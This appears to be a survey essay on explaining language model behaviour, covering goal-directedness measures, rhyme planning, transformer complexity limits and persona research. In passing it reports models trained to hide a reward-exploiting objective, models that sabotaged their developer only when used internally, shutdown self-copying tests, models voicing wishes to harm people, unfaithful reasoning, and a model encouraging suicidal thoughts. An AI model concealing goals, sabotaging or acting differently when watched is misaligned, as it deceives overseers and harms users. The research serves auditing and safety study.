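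Under the second hypothesis, a "device" follows some fixed rule, and the researcher adds up the probabilities over possible rules in the same way. The calculation gave a 99.99% probability that an agent produced a path that led reliably to where the target had been in training, but only 7% for a path that became erratic once the researchers moved the starting point. The calculation is practical only because the grid is tiny. For a large network, nobody could list all the possible goals and rules or assign each a prior probability.

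### Scoring goal-directedness

Dennett proposed that we may attribute goals to something if this helps us predict what it does. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). In their example, a mouse stands between two squares and can see which one has the cheese. The researcher first writes the supposed goal as a utility U, here +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

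The next step is to work out how a mouse with this goal would behave. It might pursue the goal badly, so the prediction includes a number β for how consistently it chooses the better option:

P(choosing a) = exp(β × U(a)) / sum over all options b of exp(β × U(b)).

If β is 0, the mouse chooses at random, and if β is very large, it almost always goes to the cheese. For any given rate of success, this formula gives the most random behaviour that achieves it, so it assumes as little as possible beyond the goal itself. The score for a single choice among n options is then

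MEG = (average of ln P(option actually chosen), using the best β) − ln(1/n).

The last term is the score for guessing that every option is equally likely, so MEG measures how much better we can predict the mouse by assuming it has the goal than by assuming it acts at random.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time. The best β is ln 3, or about 1.1, because it makes the predicted rate 90% too. The score is

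0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 + ln 2 ≈ −0.325 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37.

This score, measured in nats, is ln 2 minus the entropy of the mouse's choice, where entropy measures how unpredictable the choice is. A mouse scores 0 if it chooses at random, 0.19 if it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, and 0.69 if it always goes there. Scores add up over repeated choices, so a mouse that goes to the cheese 90% of the time scores about 7.4 nats over 20 choices. Such a record is typically about 1,600 times more probable if the mouse is pursuing the cheese at that level of skill than if it is choosing at random.

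A high score is good evidence that the behaviour isn't due to chance, but it doesn't identify a single goal. A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because its behaviour can be predicted equally well with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues point out that this could be fixed by making the score negative for agents that do worse than chance. A harder problem is that two goals get the same score if the same actions serve both in every situation tested, as with "reach the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" on the training levels of CoinRun.

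A means can also score as highly for goal-directedness as an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a mouse's moves affect whether it gets the cheese only by determining which room it ends up in, the mouse is at least as goal-directed towards some outcome concerning the room as towards the cheese. This is useful for detecting long-term goals from short-term behaviour, but we can't tell from the score whether the mouse would still go to the room if the cheese were somewhere else.

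When researchers don't know the goal in advance, they can search a large set of goals for the one that best predicts the model's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a grid where the reward covered up to four squares in a row. The best route led to the nearest of these squares, so a goal that included only the nearest ones predicted the behaviour better than the real reward did. A search can therefore find a well-fitting goal that differs from the one the agent was built to achieve.

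The result also depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. The researcher has to name some outcome beyond the text, and the score can be misleadingly low if they leave out the right one.

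### Goals that people give to language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked a narrower question, which was how fully a model uses its abilities when the prompt gives it a goal. Their measure is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and could learn their heights only by taking imprecise measurements, which it could repeat. Suppose that random choices give towers of 15 cm on average, the model's towers average 16.5 cm, and it could reach 17 cm by measuring as well as it can. Its goal-directedness would be 0.75, because it achieved 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm improvement over random choice. A model that is bad at measuring could still score 1 if it used its full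 ability.

To estimate each model's best possible performance, the researchers tested each ability separately. Every model took fewer measurements when finding the block heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but continued after measuring each one once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but not enough to reach its estimated best. The models ranked roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects a fairly stable property of each model.

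Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. They left out models trained to reason because these often made up the results of their own actions. The scores may therefore not apply to current models. The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the models to keep answers short or finish quickly, which would discourage careful measuring. So a model with a low score could still be strongly pursuing some other goal.

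Behaviour can also mislead because it depends on what a system has noticed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes simulated situations in which a model might, for example, interfere with its own shutdown or rig an assessment of itself. In one, a model could copy itself elsewhere before a shutdown. Several models scored 0, and the transcripts showed that they never considered copying themselves because they had not noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work. A model that noticed this and decided against copying itself would also have scored 0.

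Looking inside the model is one way to separate such cases. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combined behavioural tests with probes of the activations of a language model that had to find its way across a grid. The model performed about as well when the researchers changed the grid without making it easier or harder. Probes also recovered a rough map from the activations, including the positions of the model and the target, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Probes alone can't establish that the model used the map, but the agreement with its moves gives researchers a specific hypothesis to test by intervention.

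### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues used rhyming couplets to test whether a language model, which produces one token at a time, can work towards something further ahead. When they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised until the last word and only then looked for a rhyme, or it could have chosen a likely last word first and written the rest of the line to lead up to it.

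An attribution graph for the word "rabbit" included features for both "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing these features at the line break and activating a feature for "green" instead changed the probable last word. The same intervention at other positions had no effect.

The researchers also checked whether the features affected earlier words in the line. The "rabbit" features contributed to the word "like", and when the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated either the "rabbit" or the "green" features at the line break, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," for instance, it wrote about a meadow's "verdant green" when they activated "green" and the path of "a lone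 white rabbit" when they activated "rabbit".

The model represents the last word of a line before it writes the middle, so the end of the line helps to explain the middle. This supports a teleological explanation in a way that a good rhyme alone would not. However, Lindsey and colleagues found features that represent the last word in advance in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some features, or the model may not always plan.

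*What's the plan?* (2026) tests simpler methods on more models, 23 in total, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. It averages a model's activations for different rhymes and uses the difference between these averages to push the model from one rhyme towards another. This worked on all the models and also changed words before the rhyme. The paper reports similar effects for questions whose answer is a noun. For example, a model about to answer "elephant" has to write "an" rather than "a" first.

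In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) reached a less general conclusion after testing models from three families. In all three, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, more clearly in larger models, but activation patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. In this model, the rhyme depended on the activations at the first line's last word until around layer 30, and on those at the line break after that.

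The two results may be compatible. Pushing a model's activations towards a rhyme shows that later layers can respond to such information at the line break. It does not show that the model normally puts the information there and depends on it, since the model could instead get the rhyme from the first line's last word when it needs it. The evidence for planning is therefore stronger for some models than for others.

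A planned word is also a very small goal, which lasts for one line. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) studies the larger steps of a programming task, such as merging two sorted lists. It looks for an internal representation of the next step that is separate from the code the model is about to write. This requirement is useful because many pieces of code can carry out the same step, so a representation that only predicted the next few tokens would describe one way of reaching the goal rather than the goal itself.

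### Searching for a hidden objective

The strongest test of methods for finding a model's goals would use a model whose goal someone already knows. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built such a model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They say that a language model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing that objective in a wide variety of settings, including settings absent from its training. This definition doesn't require any particular representation inside the model.

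The objective concerned reward models, networks that score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning in place of human judges. The researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there. They then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of these mistakes and to hide that it was doing so.

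The researchers left five mistakes out of the second stage of training, because a model could learn to exploit the other 47 as separate habits, without a goal that connects them. One of the five was that reward models score poems higher when they end with a verse about the poem itself. The model exploited these five as well. It also exploited new mistakes described only in a prompt, and did so more when the prompt attributed the preferences to reward models than when it attributed them to other groups, such as mathematicians. A model trained without the invented documents showed much less of this behaviour. The objective "do whatever reward models score highly" therefore predicts behaviour that a list of 47 habits would not.

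Four teams who knew nothing about this training then investigated the model. Marks and colleagues measured how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about the supposed mistakes:

| Team | Access | Total hours of work before the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | 10 |
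| 4 | Could only send prompts to the model | Not found after more than 70 |

The successful teams all found the invented documents, which made up only one in 10,000 of the pretraining texts they received. Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors" and checked which features activated. One was for the mistakes of reward models, and the texts that activated it most included the invented documents. Team 2 found the same kind of feature after collecting examples of odd behaviour.

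Team 3 didn't use the model's internals, although it had the weights. It started the model's replies with text that resembled private notes, including a reminder not to mention something, and let the model continue. The continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, and the team was about to search the training data for these words when another clue led it to the documents. Team 4 noticed some odd behaviours, but couldn't rule out that someone had trained the model to do each one separately. It identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours that resulted from the objective.

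Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning, using the same sentence, turned up the same documents that the fastest team had found using interpretability. With some other sentences, sparse autoencoders did better than such a search. Access to the training data made a bigger difference, since every team that had it succeeded. Those teams found mostly etiological evidence, namely the texts from which the model had learned what reward models supposedly like.

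The game may also have been easier than a real investigation, because the documents stated the key facts outright. A goal that emerged from millions of ordinary texts would leave no such documents to find. But the game may have been harder in another way, because the model had special training to hide its objective, which few models have had. Only four teams took part, and they differed in size and background, so the times in the table can't establish which method is best. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have since released a similar model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so that others can compare methods on it.

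Anthropic has run a blind auditing game with three models that it had trained to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data. The models generally sabotaged it only when people were using them inside Anthropic. Someone who tested them only in ordinary conversations could easily have concluded that they had no such goal.

### What models report about themselves

If language models could report their own goals accurately, much of this work would be unnecessary. Lindsey and colleagues found a simple case in which a model's account of itself was wrong. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and traced how it got the right answer. One set of features estimated the sum at about 92, while another computed from the final digits, 6 and 9, that the sum must end in 5. Combining the two gave 95.

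When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: 6 and 9 make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They found the same features active during the sum in this longer conversation, so the model had not switched to the school method. They attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to add and learned to explain addition by different processes. Training on text written by people teaches it how people explain sums, but that text does not describe the features inside the model.

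The same can happen with reasons for choosing an answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and other researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a reasoning model switched to the hinted answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in about a quarter of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in about two-fifths. A reader who relied on the written reasoning would usually have missed why the answer changed.

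Self-reports can still be informative. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) recounts that models trained to write insecure code could state that their code is insecure. Its own method trains a model to report its objectives when asked. The model in the auditing game sometimes disclosed its objective before the researchers trained it to conceal this. Even afterwards, it could list all 52 supposed mistakes when asked about the invented Oxford study by name. It also rated its tendency to flatter at 8.5 out of 10 on average. Such reports gave useful clues, but an investigator would still have to check them against the model's behaviour or internals.

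### Internals first or behaviour first

Philosophers call beliefs, desires and intentions propositional attitudes. A person can believe that a coin is on the left, for example, or want it to be there. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) uses the term "propositional interpretability" for explaining AI systems by such attitudes. He proposes the long-term challenge of "thought logging", or keeping a running record of the attitudes that matter in a system. Such a log would provide teleological explanations directly, since it would include what the system was trying to achieve.

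Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object to a common way of attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to a model. Researchers list what one of these attitudes normally does, then look for an internal state that does the same things. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein defend this approach partly on the grounds that researchers have perfect access to language models' internals, even though there is less behavioural evidence about the models than about people. Friedman and Duede reply that even perfect access may not settle which attitude a state is.

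Friedman and Duede illustrate this with the difference between believing something and accepting it for practical purposes. Someone might plan a journey as if the trains will be late, without believing they will be. Either state can guide what the person does. We could tell them apart by seeing whether the assumption changes with the evidence or with what is at stake. They doubt that a probe trained on true and false sentences could make this distinction. Designing suitable training data would be a research project in itself.

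Intentions raise a similar problem. Friedman and Duede discuss the philosopher Williams, who compared the features behind rhyme planning with human intentions. Like intentions, these features concern a later outcome and help to bring it about. But an intention normally also involves commitment, and a rhyming word that the model doesn't choose can still influence how it writes the line. Williams concludes that if these features are intentions, they are not intentions in the human sense. Friedman and Duede answer that people often keep a backup plan too, and choose a way of carrying out their first plan that leaves the backup open. In their view, one can't tell what the unchosen word's influence means without seeing how the model behaves in other situations.

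They would therefore begin with behaviour, and vary a model's training, prompts, tools and previous conversation to see what changes. They borrow a neuroscience example about fish that sense their surroundings with a weak electric field. Researchers had studied the fish by applying signals to the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, the researchers realised that prey produce signals in a small area, while broad signals mostly come from other fish. They then applied narrower signals and found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

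CoinRun supports this argument, since the researchers learned about the network's goal mostly by moving the coin and opening the wall. Their first clue was a change in behaviour, and they might have learned little from looking at activations without moving the coin. But they knew which alternatives to test. Team 4 in the auditing game could vary its prompts freely and still didn't find the objective, because there were too many possibilities to try. Internal evidence can narrow these down. Friedman and Duede's position allows for this, since they want to combine mechanistic tools with behavioural tests. MacDermott and colleagues use only behaviour in their own measure, but they think that studying a network's algorithms might reveal which outcomes it pursues and whether it would keep pursuing them in new conditions.

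Investigators already have to make such judgements outside the laboratory. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an inquiry into the behaviour of a group of AI agents, including an assessment of their motives.

### Whether a goal adds anything to a mechanism

Some people doubt that there are any facts that could make such judgements right. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) states one version of this doubt in its title. A sceptic could say that the CoinRun network only turns pictures into button presses. If it presses "right" unless there is an obstacle and jumps when there is one, that rule explains why it passed through the wall, and adding that it "wants to go right" predicts nothing further. People might then mention a goal only because they like explanations that cite purposes.

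The objection is persuasive for CoinRun, where a short rule and a goal predict much the same behaviour. It is less persuasive for the model in the auditing game, where the goal predicted how the model would respond to mistakes it had never practised exploiting, including some the researchers made up later. A sceptic can reply that a mechanism must have produced that behaviour as well. Perhaps the model recalls which answers reward models supposedly score highly, then makes such answers more probable. Someone who knew this mechanism could make the same predictions without mentioning a goal.

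But having the goal may simply be having that mechanism, which represents an outcome and adjusts the answer to bring it about, whatever the outcome is. The rhyme experiment is more convincing than CoinRun for the same reason, since changing the planned word changed the words leading up to it. As with Romeo, explaining the model's behavior by its goal would remain useful even if researchers knew the whole mechanism, because the explanation would also cover another model that pursued high scores by different internal steps. It would stop being useful if the two models behaved differently once someone told them about a new mistake.

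## Formal explanation: what follows from the kind of network

"It did that because it is a language model" is sometimes a good explanation. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", without the formatting that marks a conversation, and it continued with lines of computer code instead of a poem. A language model predicts how a text continues, and those words could be part of a data file, so the model wrote the rest of the file.

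The same answer explains much less about why Claude is polite in ordinary conversation. Most chatbots are polite, but predicting the next token doesn't require politeness, and a model has to predict rude text too. Developers encourage politeness in later training.

Continuing a data file has a principled connection to being a language model, as having four legs does to being a dog. Politeness is more like the red paint on a barn. To test for a principled connection, one can define the kind and ask what else one must assume to derive the property. Deriving politeness requires adding facts about later training, which then provide most of the explanation. Applying this idea to neural networks extends psychologists' findings about everyday kinds and is not itself an experimental result.

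Researchers can define a transformer mathematically and sometimes prove what every transformer must or cannot do. This isn't possible for dogs, because nobody can define "dog" precisely enough to prove anything from the definition.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Suppose five cups labelled A to E stand in a row. Someone swaps the cups in places 1 and 3, then those in places 3 and 5, then those in places 2 and 4:

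A B C D E → C B A D E → C B E D A → C D E B A

Cup E ends in the third position. If the first two swaps had happened in the opposite order, it would have ended in the first. The problem is to find where cup E is after a thousand swaps.

A light switch is much easier to keep track of. After a thousand presses, we only need to know whether the total was odd or even, and we could count them all at once. With the cups, the order matters, so counting isn't enough.

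Several helpers could still save time by working in parallel. Two rearrangements in a row amount to a single rearrangement, so the helpers could combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at the same time. They could then combine the results in pairs until one remains. Eight swaps take three rounds, a thousand take ten, and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

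Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a limit on what such a fixed number of layers can do. They compared transformers with circuits in the sense used in computer science, which are idealised arrangements of logic gates. (Interpretability researchers use "circuit" for something else.) Each gate outputs 1 if the number of 1s among its inputs reaches some threshold. A longer input may need more gates, within limits, but the longest route from input to output has to stay the same length. The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰. The limit on transformers, applied to the cups, follows in three steps:

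1. A transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰.
2. The problem of the five cups is one of the hardest in another class, NC¹, which contains problems that circuits of simple gates can solve if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length.
3. TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes.

If all three are true, no transformer can solve the cup problem in one pass for lists of every length. The first two are theorems, but the third is a conjecture that most experts believe. A method that used a fixed number of rounds would refute it.

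The result also depends on idealisations. Merrill and Sabharwal assumed that the network stores each number with a precision that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) reaches the same limit for far higher precision than anyone could use in practice, so this assumption matters less than it seems to. A more important idealisation is that the theorem concerns perfect answers on inputs of unlimited length. Real models accept inputs only up to some maximum, such as 256,000 tokens (Kolaitis and Sengupta, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, 2026). The theorem therefore implies that no single transformer can handle ever longer lists, but it doesn't show that a particular model must fail on a list of twenty swaps, or even two thousand.

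Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, tested whether networks need more layers as lists get longer. They trained small networks on three tasks, each requiring the network to combine a list of items from a set of 60. The first was a version of the cup problem. Order also mattered in the second, but fixed-depth circuits can solve that task. The third was addition, keeping only the remainder after division by 60, so order didn't matter. For each list length, they looked for the smallest number of layers that gave over 90% accuracy.

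On the cup problem, transformers needed more layers for longer lists, as the theory predicts. A recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and updates a running record, needed only one layer at any length. But transformers also needed more layers for longer lists in the second task, even though the limit doesn't rule out solving it with a fixed number of layers. Perhaps transformers can solve only some of the problems in TC⁰, or perhaps a suitable solution exists but is hard to find through training. A network can therefore fail at a task that looks like the cup problem for reasons unrelated to the theorem.

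Merrill and colleagues also studied state-space models, such as Mamba, which resemble recurrent networks in design. They proved that common versions have the same limit as transformers, and found that these models too needed more layers for longer lists. When the researchers let each input fully determine how the model updates its record, one layer was enough.

These comparisons show that "because it is a transformer" names too narrow a kind, since the limit also applies to other networks that do all their work in a fixed number of highly parallel stages. "Because it is a language model" is too broad, since one can build a language model out of a recurrent network. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest, more speculatively, that any design as parallel as the transformer will have a similar limit. If they are right, the parallelism that makes these models practical to train at enormous scale also limits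 what they can compute in one pass.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers can solve problems like the cups if the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, much as in the pairing method. A modest increase in depth can therefore let a network handle much longer inputs, although it still needs more layers as the length keeps doubling.

### Writing out the steps

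A chatbot can avoid the limit by writing down the order of the cups after each swap. To write the next order, it needs only the last one and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from writing intermediate tokens before its answer. For an input of n tokens, the results are:

| Tokens written first | Problems the transformer can solve |
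|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | All problems like the cups, where one reads the input once and keeps track of a fixed number of possible states |
| Up to some fixed power of n | Exactly those that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n |

The last two rows assume a slightly idealised transformer. They also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal think so many steps would often be impractical. Still, the gain in the third row is real if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

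The weights can be the same in every row. The process changes, because the model now reads its own earlier output. The proof of the original limit explicitly excludes this, so the kind that explains the failure is "transformer answering in one pass". If a model writes out a thousand orders and gets the 400th wrong, the theorem doesn't explain the mistake, and we would have to look for another cause, such as a head that attended to the wrong swap.

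This explanation applies a theorem to a kind of network. Some philosophers have hoped that mathematics could explain networks more generally. Grimsley argues in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence* that non-causal explanations are more promising than causal ones because a deep network has too many connected parts for anyone to change one in isolation. Researchers have since intervened on networks in many informative ways, so this part of the argument now looks too pessimistic.

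Grimsley also points out a limit of mathematical explanation. How a classifier tells strawberries from bananas depends partly on what strawberries and bananas are like, and a theorem about the network's operations doesn't cover that. The cup problem avoids this difficulty because its right answer is a matter of mathematics. Most of what people want to know about chatbots is closer to the fruit example, since it depends partly on things outside the network.

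### Two algorithms for the same sum

Theorems establish what all networks of a given kind can or cannot do. Researchers can also train many networks of one kind and see what they have in common. A popular task for this is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. For example, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12.

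*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms that networks can learn for this task. Both place the numbers around a circle, so that a number a has the coordinates

(cos wa, sin wa).

With 12 numbers, w can be 30°. Then 9 is at 270°, with coordinates (0, −1), and 5 is at 150°, with coordinates (−0.87, 0.50).

The clock algorithm adds the two angles, using the standard formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum:

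cos(wa + wb) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.50 = 0.50

sin(wa + wb) = sin wa × cos wb + cos wa × sin wb = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.50 = 0.87

The point (0.50, 0.87) is at 60°, where the number 2 is.

The pizza algorithm takes the average of the two points, which is (−0.43, −0.25). This point is inside the circle, on a line through the centre that makes an angle of 30° with the horizontal. The average for any other pair that adds up to 2 is also on this line. For 11 and 3 it is (0.43, 0.25), on the other side of the centre. In a simple version of the algorithm, the network scores each possible answer c by how well the average (x, y) fits the line for c:

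score of c = |x × cos(wc/2) + y × sin(wc/2)|

For 9 + 5, this gives 0.50 for the answer 2, 0.35 for 5 and 0 for 8, and no answer scores higher than 0.50. The vertical bars remove any minus sign, so both sides of the centre count equally. Real networks usually do this last step a little differently.

The clock algorithm has to multiply one input's coordinates by the other's, whereas the pizza algorithm only has to multiply by fixed numbers, which can be weights, and take absolute values. Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, since |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). A network whose architecture makes it hard to multiply two activations may therefore be more likely to learn the pizza algorithm.

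The pizza algorithm also fails when the two numbers being added are on opposite sides of the circle. The average of 10 and 4, for example, is the centre, so every answer scores 0. A second circle with w = 60° solves this, because it puts 10 and 4 at the same point. But that circle can't distinguish 2 from 8, so a network needs to combine several circles.

We therefore can't tell which of the two algorithms a network uses just from knowing that it adds correctly. Yet *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number from several remainders. For example, suppose a number from 0 to 11 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and also when divided by 4. The first remainder narrows it to 2,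 5, 8 or 11, and the second to 2, 6 or 10, so the number must be 2.

The paper examines a pizza network that adds modulo 59. Since 59 is prime, it can't be divided into equal groups like this, but a network can come close. On one of the network's circles, moving from one number to the next covers 15/59 of a full turn. Four steps cover 60/59 of a turn and end almost where they began, so a neuron that responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to the numbers four above and four below it. Each group of neurons raises the scores of a different set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and all the groups raise the score of the right answer. The paper finds the same pattern in a clock network.

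Both papers can be right, because they describe the networks in different amounts of detail. The description in terms of remainders fits both networks and makes predictions that can be tested. For example, if a new network uses a circle with steps of 15/59 of a turn, its neurons should respond similarly to numbers four apart, and an experiment could show that they don't. This answers the objection that any two things look alike if the description is vague enough. "It adds" is also true of both networks, but it doesn't make such predictions.

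The shared algorithm doesn't follow from the task alone, either, because a network could store the answers to all 59 × 59 = 3,481 sums. If training reliably produces circles instead, the kind that explains them is something like "network that gradient descent has trained to do modular addition". That still leaves open why gradient descent produces circles.

### Regularities in large networks

Scaling laws are the best-known regularities across language models. They relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of text it learned from. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula of this form to a large number of training runs:

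loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and the data became. They estimated a at about 0.34, so making a model ten times as large reduces the second term to a little less than half its size.

Such a law supports some explanations of why one model predicts text better than another. For example, a developer may find that a disappointing model was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. But like the ideal gas law, the formula describes a pattern but not what produces it. It also predicts only the average loss over many tokens, so two models with the same loss can be good at different things. A clock network and a pizza network could both have a loss near zero, and the loss wouldn't show which algorithm either had learned.

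Large networks might also come to represent the world in similar ways, as Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). One of their tests compared vision models with language models, using pictures and their captions. Suppose a vision model represents a picture of a dog most similarly to pictures of a wolf and a fox, while a language model represents the dog's caption most similarly to the captions for a wolf and a cat. One of the two nearest neighbours matches, so the score is 0.5. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to match vision models more closely, but even the best scores were only about 0.16 out of 1. The trend supports the hypothesis, but with scores this low, the models could still represent the world very differently.

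*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) offers newer evidence on a narrower subject, how language models represent characters. The researchers asked three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a pirate and a ghost. They recorded each model's average activations as it answered the same questions in each role, then looked for the directions along which these averages varied most.

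The most important direction was nearly the same in all three models. It had roles like reviewer and consultant at one end and roles like bard and ghost at the other, and the roles' positions along it correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. The next two directions, which captured finer distinctions, were less similar across the models. On the second, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and each of them. Gemma's third direction was almost unrelated to those of the other two models. Three models are a small sample, and they probably learned from much of the same text, which could explain the similarity even if networks have no general tendency to converge.

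### The character a model is playing

Each model's usual chatbot character was close to the consultant's end of the main direction. This fits Marks and colleagues' persona selection model. On their account, pretraining teaches a model to predict what many sorts of people and characters would write, later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and much of a chatbot's behaviour depends on what the Assistant is like. This kind of explanation is formal because it cites a kind of character, but it can also lead to a teleological explanation because the character may have goals.

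The best evidence comes from models that researchers trained to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests. Some of these models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. The connection is indirect. A person who secretly puts security holes in other people's programs is more likely than most to be malicious, so a model that learned to play such a person might show malice elsewhere.

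If this is right, the same code should have a different effect when it is evidence of a different character. Researchers tested this by changing the training requests to ask for insecure code explicitly. A programmer who writes insecure code on request isn't being malicious, and the models trained this way did not become broadly hostile. The code was essentially the same in both cases, so the code alone cannot explain the difference.

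Lu and colleagues tested the effect of character by changing a model's activations. They defined an "Assistant Axis" as the difference between the model's average activations in its usual character and in the other roles. Pushing the activations a little away from the Assistant made models more willing to fully take on another identity, instead of saying, for example, that they were an AI that could help with legal questions. Pushing harder often produced a mystical or theatrical style.

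Models also move along this axis without any intervention. Requests for help with coding keep them close to the Assistant, while emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature can draw them away. In a conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. The researchers mitigated this behaviour by keeping Llama's activations within the normal range on the axis. This intervention gives the explanation by character a mechanistic basis, although the directions Lu and colleagues found for roles account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' activations during ordinary conversations.

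These explanations allow exceptions, but the theorem about cups does not. A chatbot that encourages self-harm seems to be failing as an assistant, much as a furless blick seemed defective to Haward's participants, and we would still think that assistants are supposed to be helpful. If a transformer could track cups through lists of every length in one pass, however, one of the theorem's assumptions would have to be false.

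Explanations by character can also become circular. If someone says that a model lied because it was playing a liar, and the lie is the only evidence that it was playing one, the explanation just restates that the model lied. The explanation needs independent evidence, such as the model's behaviour on unrelated questions or its position on an axis that researchers had measured beforehand.

Marks and colleagues discuss some behaviour that doesn't fit any sensible character. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out that this was right, answered "No", and then corrected itself. They suggest that the model was trying to play the Assistant and doing it badly, like an actor with contradictory instructions. This may be true, but if one can always explain odd behaviour as bad acting, no behaviour will count against the theory. To avoid this, one would have to say in advance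 which mistakes come from the character and which from the model's limited abilities.

They are themselves unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. In one experiment, they wrote a message in which a user was tossing a coin to decide between two tasks, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's message. In one version, heads meant a probability problem that the model generally prefers, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. The model wrote "heads" with 88% probability and "tails" with 1%. The model with only pretraining was typically close to even in such tests. The Assistant wasn't tossing the coin or reporting the result, so its preferences should have made no difference if the model was simply predicting what each character would say.

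### Choosing the right kind

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a neural network, a language model, a member of the Claude family and, in most conversations, an assistant. If we studied only this model and found that it favours heads, we couldn't tell which of these kinds explained the preference. Even a complete account of the mechanism wouldn't settle this, because it would show how this model favours heads but not which other models would too.

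Comparisons across models can separate the kinds, provided that the models differ in one respect and are alike in others:

| Comparison | What is the same | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers and recurrent networks tracking cups | Task | Architecture |
| Transformers that answer at once and ones that write out steps | Architecture | Number of steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after later training | Architecture and pretraining | Later training |
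| Models trained on unrequested and requested insecure code | Code | What the code implies about the character |
| Gemma, Qwen and Llama playing the same roles | Roles and questions | Model family |

The third comparison rules out "because it is a language model" as a full explanation of the preference for heads, since the pretrained version was a language model too. It doesn't show whether the preference comes from having an assistant character in general or from Anthropic's way of training one. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the experiment on other companies' assistants.

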